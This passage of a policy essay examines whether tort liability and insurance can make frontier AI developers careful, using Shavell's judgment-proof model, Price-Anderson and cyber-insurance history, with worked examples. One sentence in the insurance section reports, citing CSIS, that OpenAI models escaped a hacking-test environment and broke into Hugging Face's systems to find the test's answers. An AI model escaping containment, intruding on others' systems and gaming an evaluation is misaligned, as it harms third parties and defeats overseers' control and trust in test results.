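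Under negligence, an injurer that takes due care, x*, owes nothing if an accident happens, so it bears only the cost of that care. It complies if x* is less than x + p(x)W for every lower level of care x, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and W is the injurer's wealth, the most it can pay. Negligence can make an injurer careful when strict liability would not, because due care removes its liability altogether, while under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely.

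The leash from the dog-walking example costs 3 and reduces the chance of a bite from 15% to 10%. Under strict liability, it saves the owner 5% of his assets on average, so he buys it only if he has at least 60. Under negligence, it saves him 15%, so he buys it if he has at least 20. An owner with less than 20 won't buy it under either rule, although a bite does 100 of harm.

In the next example, which is not Shavell's, a developer has assets of $200 billion and its new model has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. A safety measure would cut the chance to 0.5%. For the last row, assume that courts consider the measure due care and that any developer adopting it owes nothing.

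| | Without the measure | With the measure | Gain from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $50 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Developer's expected payment under strict liability | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer's expected payment under negligence | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |

If the measure costs $5 billion, it would bring society a net gain of $20 billion, but the developer won't adopt it under either rule. Even negligence, which doubles the developer's incentive, leaves that incentive at 8% of what it should be.

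Even the $2 billion figure is right only if a jury would excuse a careful developer after a $5 trillion disaster. If juries excused careful developers only half the time, the measure would be worth $1.5 billion to the developer. If hindsight bias were so strong that juries never did, it would be worth $1 billion, the same as under strict liability.

The developer also has too little reason to hold the model back. Suppose the measure doesn't exist and the model is worth $3 billion to the developer and nothing to anyone else. The developer will release it, because its expected payment is only $2 billion, although the expected harm is $50 billion.

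Shavell's model treats care as effort, which doesn't use up money that victims could have collected. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, because a company likely to go bankrupt pays for precautions partly with money its victims would otherwise collect. Trout points out, following Shavell, that this matters less when accidents are unlikely. With a 1% chance of ruin, a dollar of safety spending costs the owners about 99 cents, so the effect is trivial for a rare catastrophe.

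### Whether negligence is enough

Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem to argue for negligence over strict liability. In one example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. The first carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the second carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion but earns a considerably larger profit. Under strict liability the developer chooses the second, since it loses everything in either disaster. Under negligence it may choose the first, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care.

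He adds that the liability rule can affect who makes the decision inside a company. Under negligence, a company's top lawyer can tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer can't say this, and the decision is more likely to fall to businesspeople and programmers who worry less about the risk.

However, the developer's assets limit the incentive in the two-release example. If the developer has $200 billion, choosing the safer release saves it at most 1% of that, or $2 billion. It will choose the more dangerous release if that brings in an extra $3 billion, even though the expected harm is $40 billion higher.

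The same limit undermines part of another of Ramakrishnan's examples, given in a footnote. In it, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The costs in the last two columns, in millions of dollars, follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
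|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society is best off with the comprehensive programme, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt the two stronger programmes. This is true of the advanced programme if courts accept it as due care, because 50 is less than 60. But the comprehensive programme costs twice what the developer would expect to lose with no programme. If courts require it, the developer will choose the basic programme and risk losing a negligence suit.

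On these figures, the developer would adopt the comprehensive programme only if it had at least $30 billion under negligence, or $37.5 billion under strict liability. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence does better, but here it makes a difference only for companies between those two figures, which is a narrow range. He also accepts that neither rule gives companies enough incentive to prevent harms this large.

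### Gambling when ruin is near

Liability may even make a company more reckless once it has done serious harm. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a judgment it can't pay may "gamble for resurrection" by taking new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Its owners have little left to lose if the gamble fails.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has $200 billion and can rush out a new model for $20 billion. The launch has a 10% chance of bringing in $150 billion and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Normally the developer wouldn't rush the model out, since the average revenue of $15 billion doesn't cover the cost.

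Now suppose the developer expects to lose a $300 billion lawsuit over an earlier model. If it waits for the verdict, its owners get nothing. If the launch succeeds, it has $330 billion, pays the judgment and keeps $30 billion. A 10% chance of $30 billion is better than nothing, so the owners favour the launch. The $20 billion would otherwise have gone to the victims of the first model, and the victims of a second catastrophe would collect very little.

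Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule may weaken this incentive. Under that rule, the developer has a better chance of winning the first suit, and it may worry that further recklessness would turn the jury against it. But he expects any form of liability to create the incentive to some degree, which is especially worrying in an industry already racing to build more powerful systems.

Trout cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. These findings fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that struggling companies can't afford safety.

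He also describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that takes into account that the owners of a failed company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If lawsuits are the main threat to a company's survival, it may therefore be more careful than Shavell's model predicts, and sometimes more careful than is best for society. If unprofitable products are the bigger threat, it spends less on safety than Shavell's model predicts.

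### How much developers have to lose

Trout tests whether developers are judgment-proof by asking if each could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurance could cover for one company.

In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions, so they passed the test easily. Trout thought that many of the start-ups would fail it. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion. It had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024 and, by its own projections, could lose as much as $14 billion in 2026. Most of its assets, such as algorithms and skilled staff, were ones that creditors can't easily sell. It might have been able to raise the money if the disaster didn't frighten its investors away.

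A $20 billion liability is small compared with the disasters discussed in this debate. The table shows how much of three losses a company could pay, using Friedman's figures for the hurricane and the pandemic.

| Loss | Company with $20 billion | Company with $200 billion | Company with $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's test, $20 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hurricane Katrina, $125 billion | 16% | 100% | 100% |
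| Coronavirus pandemic, $16 trillion | 0.1% | 1.3% | 12.5% |

Nobody could pay for the damage from a pandemic, though the largest technology companies could pay for the damage from a hurricane. A company's market value also overstates what victims could collect, because that value would probably collapse after the company's model had killed thousands of people. The prospect of that collapse would itself deter carelessness, since the owners would lose the money with or without a lawsuit. But the collapse would leave less for a court to take, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the owners less additional reason to be careful.

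Trout concludes that other problems, especially the race for market share, probably distort developers' behaviour at least as much as the judgment-proof problem does. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is a reasonable guess about insurable losses, but it doesn't show that the judgment-proof problem is minor for a $5 trillion loss, where another $80 billion would cover less than 2% of the harm.

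Trout cites research on environmental damage by other industries, including a 2019 study by Judson Boomhower, as strong evidence that limited assets make companies less careful and that compulsory insurance can help.

### Bailouts

A government may decide that it can't let a major AI developer fail. If the owners expect a rescue, they have even less to lose than the company's assets. In the $5 trillion example, if they expect a rescue to save half of their stake, the safety measure is worth $500 million to them under strict liability instead of $1 billion.

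Trout thinks a government rescue would require a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and an industry that the government considers essential. He finds the second condition increasingly likely, because American administrations of both parties have come to see AI as vital to the economy and national security. The government could also rescue companies through cheap loans or generous contracts.

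Public anger might lead to a crackdown rather than a bailout, and Trout notes that the more likely a crackdown is, the less likely a bailout becomes. His brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that the companies responsible got little charity, although they relied on the government's emergency services and funds. Ramakrishnan adds that even if a bailout saves the company, the directors and senior managers who decide how much risk to take may still lose their money, reputation and power.

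Government relief for victims need not weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm the way a bailout for its owners would. If the government pays victims and then recovers whatever it can from the developer, the owners lose as much as they would have without the relief. The incentive weakens only if the developer keeps money it would otherwise have had to pay.

In principle, the government could charge developers in advance for the protection it is likely to give them. Trout finds that governments do this badly. The American programmes for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge essentially flat rates, so a policyholder saves nothing by being safer.

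### Minimum assets and personal liability

The most direct remedy would require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they train or release dangerous models. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a rule can help, but that the best minimum is always less than the full harm.

In his example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and the rest would gain 15, so only those who would gain 15 should take part. Anyone with assets below 50 expects to pay less than 5 in damages, and so takes part even for a gain of 5. Requiring assets of at least 50 stops people who would gain only 5, but it also excludes poorer people who would gain 15. Compulsory insurance works better in this case because people need only enough assets to pay a premium of 10.

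A minimum of $5 trillion would exclude every AI developer, which amounts to a ban. A minimum of $200 billion would exclude most start-ups without making the remaining companies any more careful, because it wouldn't change what they stood to lose. Trout adds that a higher minimum would put more companies at risk of having to close, which might encourage the gambling that Ramakrishnan describes.

In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh rework Shavell's model for injurers who can influence how large a harm is, instead of how likely it is. They find that banning everyone who couldn't pay in full can then be the best policy. Ramakrishnan's two releases are an example. A developer with $200 billion has no financial reason under strict liability to reduce a possible harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, because it would lose everything either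 way.

Personal liability would instead let victims collect from the people who run the company. Shareholders normally risk only what they have invested. Trout counts Musk's fortune, about $374 billion in mid-2025, as a reason to think xAI could pay, but Musk could normally let the company go bankrupt and keep the rest of his money.

Ramakrishnan proposes penalties that directors and senior managers would pay from their personal wealth after certain catastrophes. Few of them could pay for much of the damage, so the penalties would be meant to deter. How well they worked would depend on how much of the company the directors and managers owned.

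A chief executive who owns 1% of the $200 billion developer and has another $500 million would lose $50 million through her shares if the company adopted the $5 billion safety measure. Halving the 1% chance of ruin would save her $10 million on average if she could lose only her shares, and $12.5 million if she could lose her whole fortune. Personal liability therefore wouldn't persuade her to adopt the measure. But a director with no shares and $10 million in savings might support it even if it cost far more than the harm it prevented, because it would protect his savings and cost him nothing.

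Prison is a stronger threat than a fine to people who have little money to lose, or who have so much at stake in the company's success that fines hardly matter. Shavell mentions criminal penalties as a remedy, but notes that they are costly for society to impose.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman, a law student who worked on the idea at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not. He models this on the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. A formula would set each company's share according to how risky the company was, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

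This would make more money available to compensate victims. If five developers had $200 billion each, victims of a $5 trillion disaster could collect up to $1 trillion instead of $200 billion. The measure that halves one developer's risk would be worth $1 billion to that developer, as before, and another $1 billion to each of its four rivals. The total of $5 billion is only a fifth of the benefit to society, but the industry as a whole would have a reason to pay $4 billion for the measure.

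The developer might still not take the safety measure, because it has no more reason to be careful than before. The outcome depends on its rivals, who would have to learn about the danger and then pay for the measure or insist on it, and each would prefer the others to do so. Friedman hopes that developers would agree on common safety practices, outside audits and the sharing of tools that make models safer. He would exempt these agreements from competition law if necessary.

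He also considers the opposite danger, that developers would take more risks because their rivals would share the bill. His main answer is to charge rivals only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. But he would consider exceptions, such as for a company close to a breakthrough in safety. This would bail out the company at its rivals' expense, and nearly every developer would probably claim to qualify.

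The formula would also have to measure risk accurately. Computing power and revenue are easy to measure but mostly reflect a developer's size. If the formula used them, a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe no less, and a large, careful company might owe more than a small, reckless one. A severe disaster could bankrupt the careful company along with all the others. A smaller disaster could leave several developers close to bankruptcy at once, each with a reason to take bigger risks.

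The American nuclear industry offers a partial test of whether shared liability leads companies to police one another. Since 1975, nuclear operators have had to help pay for a major accident at anyone's plant when the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance. According to Trout, they did not set up an effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. He suggests that a shared bill that arrives only after a disaster may be too remote to make companies cooperate.

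Nuclear plant owners did cooperate after the Three Mile Island accident. The industry's new safety institute inspected plants and once got a plant owner's chief executive removed. But companies that depend on a shared reputation may also help one another hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

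### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear operators share liability under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. The Act limits what operators must pay for an accident and requires them to carry insurance up to that limit. Liability is also exclusive, so the operator pays even if another company, such as a supplier, was at fault. The public effectively bears any harm above the limit.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar bargain for AI. Frontier developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They would have to carry insurance for these events. Victims would have only one company to sue, and insurers would have a clearer idea of how much they might owe.

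Trout defends limiting the liability of companies that already can't pay in full, which sounds perverse, by arguing that bankruptcy limits it anyway. If the law sets the limit well above what a developer owns and requires the developer to insure the difference, the developer has to account for more of the harm than it does now. He argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a limit, and he doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it would make them do less.

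Weil rejects the comparison because, he says, regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He therefore wants AI developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst disasters, whereas the Act passes that risk to the public. He thinks the Act makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He also says the regulation that came with the Act, which Congress strengthened in 1974, almost entirely stifled nuclear power.

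Which of them is right depends partly on the size of the company. For a developer with $200 billion, a limit of $200 billion makes no difference, since a court couldn't collect more than that anyway. For a company with $2 trillion, the same limit would cut the value of the safety measure from $10 billion to $1 billion. Trout's defence of the limit therefore works for start-ups but not for the largest technology companies, which have more to lose than the limit he has in mind.

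Weil also has a good answer to the claim that a higher limit would only make developers do less. Society is better off if developers don't release models whose expected harm is greater than their benefits. Trout's stronger argument is that developers don't capture all the benefits of their models, so full liability might also stop releases that are worth the risk.

For start-ups, the plan depends on insurance. To reach a $200 billion limit, a developer with $20 billion would need a $180 billion policy, which is nine times the most that Trout later judged commercial insurers could cover for a single company.

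## Whether insurers can price and reduce the risk

Nobody sells the $180 billion policy that such a start-up would need, but a smaller policy could still change how the start-up behaves. A lawsuit over a future disaster may never come, and the start-up may not be able to pay if it does, but an insurance premium is due every year. Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain more dangerous capabilities.

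### From a possible lawsuit to a yearly bill

Suppose a start-up with $2 billion has a model with a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm, and the law requires it to insure against the full amount. Before selling a policy, the insurer examines the company and estimates the risk. If the estimate is right, the premium is $100 million a year, plus the insurer's costs and profit. The insurer can also require particular safeguards, inspect the company during the year, and refuse to pay a claim if the company broke the policy's terms.

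Insurers sometimes work to reduce risks as well as price them. Trout notes that American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Now suppose a $30 million safety measure would halve the chance of the disaster, preventing $50 million of expected harm a year. The table shows how many millions of dollars the measure would save the start-up under strict liability, before subtracting the measure's cost.

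| | Expected cost without the measure | Expected cost with the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Full insurance, cheaper with the measure | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Full insurance at a fixed premium | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Insurance above the first $2 billion, at a fixed premium | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Without insurance, the start-up won't buy the measure, because it can lose only its own $2 billion. With insurance, it will buy the measure if doing so cuts its premium from $100 million to $50 million. But if the measure doesn't lower the premium, insurance makes the start-up less careful, because the insurer bears the whole loss. Economists call this moral hazard.

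In the last row, the start-up pays the first $2 billion of any claim itself. Trout says Weil prefers a version of this in which the insurer pays only after the company's assets run out. This arrangement removes the moral hazard but gives the start-up no more reason to be careful than it had without insurance. To give it more reason, the insurer has to know whether the company has taken the measure, and either charge a lower premium if it has or require the measure as a condition of cover.

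The premium also depends on how often victims win. If they could trace only a fifth of such disasters to the model, an accurate premium would be $20 million and the measure would save $10 million. Commenting on a state report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance does little without liability. Making it compulsory doesn't help if the law shields developers or victims rarely win, because premiums then no longer reflect the risk. Insurance therefore can't solve the problems of proof that defeat a claim by the owner of a clinic wrecked by an untraceable worm.

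Liability insurance can also be wasteful. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* points out that many accident victims already have health insurance, so the public pays for a second layer of cover through higher prices. Strict liability would greatly increase this duplication and could leave people worse off even if it made AI safer. The objection is weaker for catastrophes because, as Trout notes, existing policies leave the economy largely uninsured against them.

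### Developers who ignore the risk

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that irrational developers will press ahead regardless of liability. The problem can arise even if developers' estimates of harm are right on average. Suppose that five companies could each release the same model, which would earn $60 million and do $100 million of expected harm. All of them can pay for the harm in full, and they estimate it at $40 million, $70 million, $100 million, $130 million and $160 million. Four hold the model back, but the company with the lowest estimate expects to profit and releases it.

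Trout compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimates the item's value. In a race to build powerful AI, the company that moves fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Even an idealistic founder may release a model for the good of humanity in the mistaken belief that it is safe, and the more idealistic founders there are, the more likely it is that one of them makes that mistake. Trout adds that founders of technology start-ups are unusually optimistic and that their investors reward big gambles.

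Weil replies that compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious decision-maker. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy would have to persuade its investors to put up enough money to cover the risk themselves, or not deploy the model. In the example, an insurer that charged an accurate premium of $100 million would stop all five companies.

There are reasons to expect insurers to be more cautious. Their business depends on estimating risks, and Trout cites research suggesting that they have learned to charge more when a risk is uncertain. Regulators also check that they could survive a very bad year. For example, European insurers must hold enough capital to cover reasonably foreseeable losses over a year with 99.5% confidence.

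But insurers compete too. If five insurers made the same errors as the five developers, the most optimistic would win the business with a premium of $40 million, and the model would still be released. If insurers charged double for uncertain risks, the lowest offer would rise to $80 million, which would be enough to stop the release in this example but not if the errors were larger.

Weil's exception for companies that raise their own money is another weakness. People who invest in an optimistic founder's company probably share some of that optimism, so the exception may be easiest to use for the developers who most need someone cautious to judge their risks.

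### The record of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers will do little to make AI safer because they did little to make computers more secure. Insurance against cyberattacks grew after 2002, when California began requiring companies to tell people about thefts of their personal data. Victims sued, and companies bought insurance against the suits.

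In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials and insurers hoped that insurers would learn from past claims which defences worked, and that companies would adopt those defences to get discounts, much as homeowners install smoke detectors to get fire insurance. Insurers could also update their policies every year, while a new regulation might take many years.

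The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers never worked out which defences to reward. They lacked data, because companies had to report thefts of personal information but could keep most other attacks secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so last year's claims were a poor guide to this year's. In 2019 and 2020 insurers were unprepared for a surge in claims for ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

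Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company might truthfully answer that it requires a second proof of identity at login, even though it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts. An inspection would find the gap. But most insurers lack the expertise to do one, and customers who dislike intrusive checks can go to a competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. This is close to the fixed premium in the table, under which a safety measure saves the company nothing.

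Insurers have made it harder to learn from cyberattacks, because they supply some of the lawyers who keep findings out of investigators' reports. An insurer may therefore pay a claim without knowing which defences the customer had in place when the attack succeeded. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped companies limit their liability but did little to prevent attacks.

Another problem is that many customers can suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and almost never more than 25 claims. But if all the customers rely on the same software and suffer losses together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer now needs to have $10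 billion available.

Cyber insurers face a version of this risk because businesses depend on the same few operating systems and cloud providers. The insurers have asked the government to share the largest losses. Without a clear promise of help, many have excluded attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure and limited how much insurance they sell.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to happen with AI. Companies have little reason to publicise their failures, AI systems are harder to inspect than ordinary computer networks, and most businesses rely on models from a few developers. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore predict that AI insurers will base premiums on crude measures such as company size, and that only regulation imposed before harm occurs will make developers change how they test and protect their models.

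They do make exceptions for risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and could become frequent enough for insurers to predict. Wolff has since written, in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), that rules requiring companies to disclose AI risks and incidents could let insurers price and manage a wider range of risks.

The comparison with cyber insurance is strong for data and correlated losses, but weaker for inspections. Cyber insurers sell policies to a huge number of ordinary businesses, so they can't spend much on inspecting each one. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and an insurer that charged one of them $100 million a year could easily afford a $5 million inspection.

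### When insurers do reduce harm

Trout (2026) replies directly to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance against AI risks, though he finished the research before joining.

In his longer article, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only where companies would otherwise take too little care, and that elsewhere insurers at best undo the moral hazard they create. He sees little room for improvement with faulty products, since customers already avoid those, and much more with rare disasters that hurt bystanders.

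Several other conditions affect whether insurers make the effort. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers that specialise in one industry tend to do better, as do mutuals, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A mutual's customers benefit directly from fewer losses and put pressure on one another to be careful. Clear and strict liability also helps, because it reduces the gain from hiring lawyers instead of preventing accidents.

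Studies of pollution fit this account fairly well. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to increase harm, whereas insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce it. But Trout acknowledges that insurers struggle when harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, and when the danger comes from criminals. The second problem applies to one of the main threats in this debate, a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon.

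Trout also compares four kinds of catastrophe insurance to see whether insurers can price rare events.

| Risk | What insurers handled well | Where they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Estimated the accident rate with very little data | Refused to cover the first plants without government help |
| Terrorism | Began modelling the risk after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Had not foreseen those attacks, lost $32.5 billion, then cut cover or left the market |
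| Pandemics | Priced the risk in life insurance | Did not foresee long lockdowns when insuring businesses against interruptions |
| Cyberattacks | Kept total premiums above total losses | Did not foresee the surge in ransomware |

Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a catastrophe fairly well if they have thought about it in advance, even when its probability is very uncertain, but that catastrophes they didn't foresee ruin them. He points out that governments didn't foresee September 11 or the lockdowns either, and recommends exercises in which insurers work through possible AI disasters.

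The nuclear case is his best evidence. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while the latest government report at the time estimated one in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate was impressive, but a premium of the right order of magnitude can still be too inaccurate to change behaviour. If the insurer in the earlier example put the start-up's risk at a third of its true level, the premium would be $33 million. The safety measure would then save the start-up only $17 million and cost $30 million, so the start-up wouldn't buy it.

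AI is also harder to observe in some respects than a reactor, because an insurer may not have access to the most dangerous models. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers couldn't properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict who can use some of them. When an insurer does have access, it can deliberately attack a model to see how it fails, which Trout rightly says is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant.

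Trout also disputes the pessimistic account of cyber insurance. He says insurers have recently started scanning customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire, and now agree on certain defences to require. This is an improvement, although he gives no estimate of how many attacks it has prevented. He adds that cyber insurance is profitable, but that doesn't rebut Schwarcz and Wolff, who accept that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent and deny only that it makes their customers safer.

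His argument about activity levels is better. Even a premium that ignores a company's safeguards makes the company pay more when it does more. Without insurance, the start-up would release its model if doing so were worth $60 million, because its expected liability is only $20 million. A $100 million premium would deter the release, even if the insurer knew nothing about the start-up's safety measures.

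Insurance premiums give AI developers a reason to reduce risk only if they rise with the danger, which a developer's revenue or number of users may not measure. According to CSIS, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in July 2026 when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. A premium based on revenue would have given OpenAI no reason to run fewer such tests or contain them better.

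### A narrow mandate and a mutual

Trout doesn't expect the market to insure AI catastrophes without government intervention. He suggests requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents and leaving routine losses to the ordinary market. Ideally, the developers would all buy this insurance from one mutual they owned jointly. The rule would also bar pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Captives don't help rival developers coordinate, and Trout thinks they depend too much on their parents to restrain them.

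A single mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, would stop them from shopping around for the most optimistic underwriter. The mutual could also pay for safety research that helps every member, which each developer would otherwise prefer to leave to its rivals. Insurance is already exempt from much of American competition law, though the mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer. If the developers wouldn't form a mutual, the government could make insurers cover them through a joint-underwriting company, a shared pool for risks that ordinary insurers won't cover. Trout thinks this would be more expensive and more adversarial than a mutual.

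In the nuclear industry, a joint-underwriting company called American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only members of the industry's safety institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The industry set up the institute and the mutual after Three Mile Island. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit.

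It is hard to say how much of the credit insurers deserve. The Three Mile Island accident happened when American Nuclear Insurers was already covering plants against claims by the public, and Trout concedes that sceptics have a point here. A strong federal regulator can also revoke a plant's licence, which he describes as an important check when pressure from other companies fails. The nuclear record is therefore evidence that insurers can add something to regulation, but not that they can replace it.

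Trout suggests that a mutual could also deal with the overconfident developer, since its members would have a say in one another's behaviour. If the five companies in the earlier example voted on the release, the one with the lowest estimate would lose by four votes to one. But this works because some companies overestimate the harm while others underestimate it. If every company's estimate were half as large, only two of the five would still expect the release to do more than $60 million of harm, and they would lose the vote. A board elected by developers would probably share the industry's optimism, but Weil's outside insurer might not.

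A mutual's assets would be limited too. If it could pay at most $20 billion, it would have no financial reason to make a $5 trillion disaster less severe, just as a developer that can't pay in full has none. Trout hopes that precautions against insurable disasters will also reduce the worst risks, to the extent that they share causes. Weil's punitive damages depend on much the same hope, which could fail if a company finds it cheaper to patch small failures than to fix the causes they share with large ones.

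### The market in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by trying not to cover it. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. According to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025), another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper that the technology was too much of a "black box". Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint.

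Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have since filed to use AI exclusions. CSIS cites a report in *The Information* that state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests by April. Not every insurer will use the permission it has obtained, and AIG says it has no current plans to. In July the company that writes the standard wording confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

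Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, but the developers are short of insurance too. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Trout puts the most that commercial insurers could provide to one company at $20 billion, and OpenAI's cover is 1.5% of that. It is also a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captive insurers.

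A small market for AI insurance is growing. Armilla covers losses from errors and underperformance, up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. AIUC requires its customers to pass an outside evaluation every quarter. This is much closer to a real inspection than the questionnaires that Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to use.

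Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that the market for AI insurance will grow into a large business, as cyber insurance did. American cyber insurance now brings in $16.6 billion. They also point out that many older policies cover AI losses without mentioning them. Their prediction may well be right for ordinary losses, but cyber insurance grew large while excluding many catastrophes, so its growth doesn't suggest that insurers will cover an AI catastrophe.

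Riedenstein sees a possible benefit in insurers' retreat, because businesses that can't get insurance may demand safer AI systems. CSIS worries instead that businesses will stop adopting AI. Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI, paid for the CSIS report. Either outcome could happen among ordinary businesses. For frontier developers, the retreat means that no insurer has enough money at stake to insist on better safeguards.

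The market so far supports Schwarcz and Wolff on catastrophes. Insurers have responded to scarce data and correlated losses with exclusions and low limits, as they did with cyberattacks. This is also consistent with Trout's argument, since he expected this response and wants a mandate because of it, but nobody has tried his mandate. The evidence is worse for Weil's plan, which needs insurers willing to sell large policies. If a legislature required $10 billion of cover today, companies rich enough to self-insure could release their models without any insurer's approval, while most start-ups couldn't release theirs at all.

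## Over-deterrence and the effect on innovation

Keeping a start-up's model off the market is a good result only if the model would have done more harm than good. The common complaint that liability discourages innovation doesn't take this into account. Shavell replies that a company that receives all the benefits of an activity and pays for all the harm will give up the activity only if it does society more harm than good. An English judge took the same view of dangerous machines in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). He thought the law ought to suppress a machine if the profit from it won't pay for the damage it does.

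The complaint is much stronger when some of the benefit goes to other people, as with the dog walks that scared off burglars. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes but captures only part of the benefit will do too little. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer 10 and give other people benefits worth 15 that they don't pay for. Even with reasonable care, the expected harm is 12. The table compares this model with one that has no such spillover.

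| | Developer's benefit | Benefit to others | Expected harm | Net gain to society | Developer's payoff under strict liability | Developer's payoff under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With spillover | 10 | 15 | 12 | 13 | −2 | 10 |
| Without spillover | 10 | 0 | 12 | −2 | −2 | 10 |

A strictly liable developer withholds both models, and a careful developer under a negligence rule releases both, so each rule gets one case right. (A jury might find the second release careless in itself, but to do so it would have to work out that nobody else benefits.)

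More generally, if the developer gains b from a release, other people gain e and the expected harm is h, the release makes society better off when b + e is greater than h. Under strict liability, the developer goes ahead only if b alone is greater than h, which prevents some worthwhile releases. Under negligence, the developer goes ahead whenever b is positive, which allows some releases that make society worse off.

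The law professor Keith Hylton argued in 2008 that the choice between the two rules should depend on these external benefits, and Ramakrishnan builds on his work. *The Domain of Torts* makes the related claim that American courts already apply different rules depending on whether an activity's benefits are private or public.

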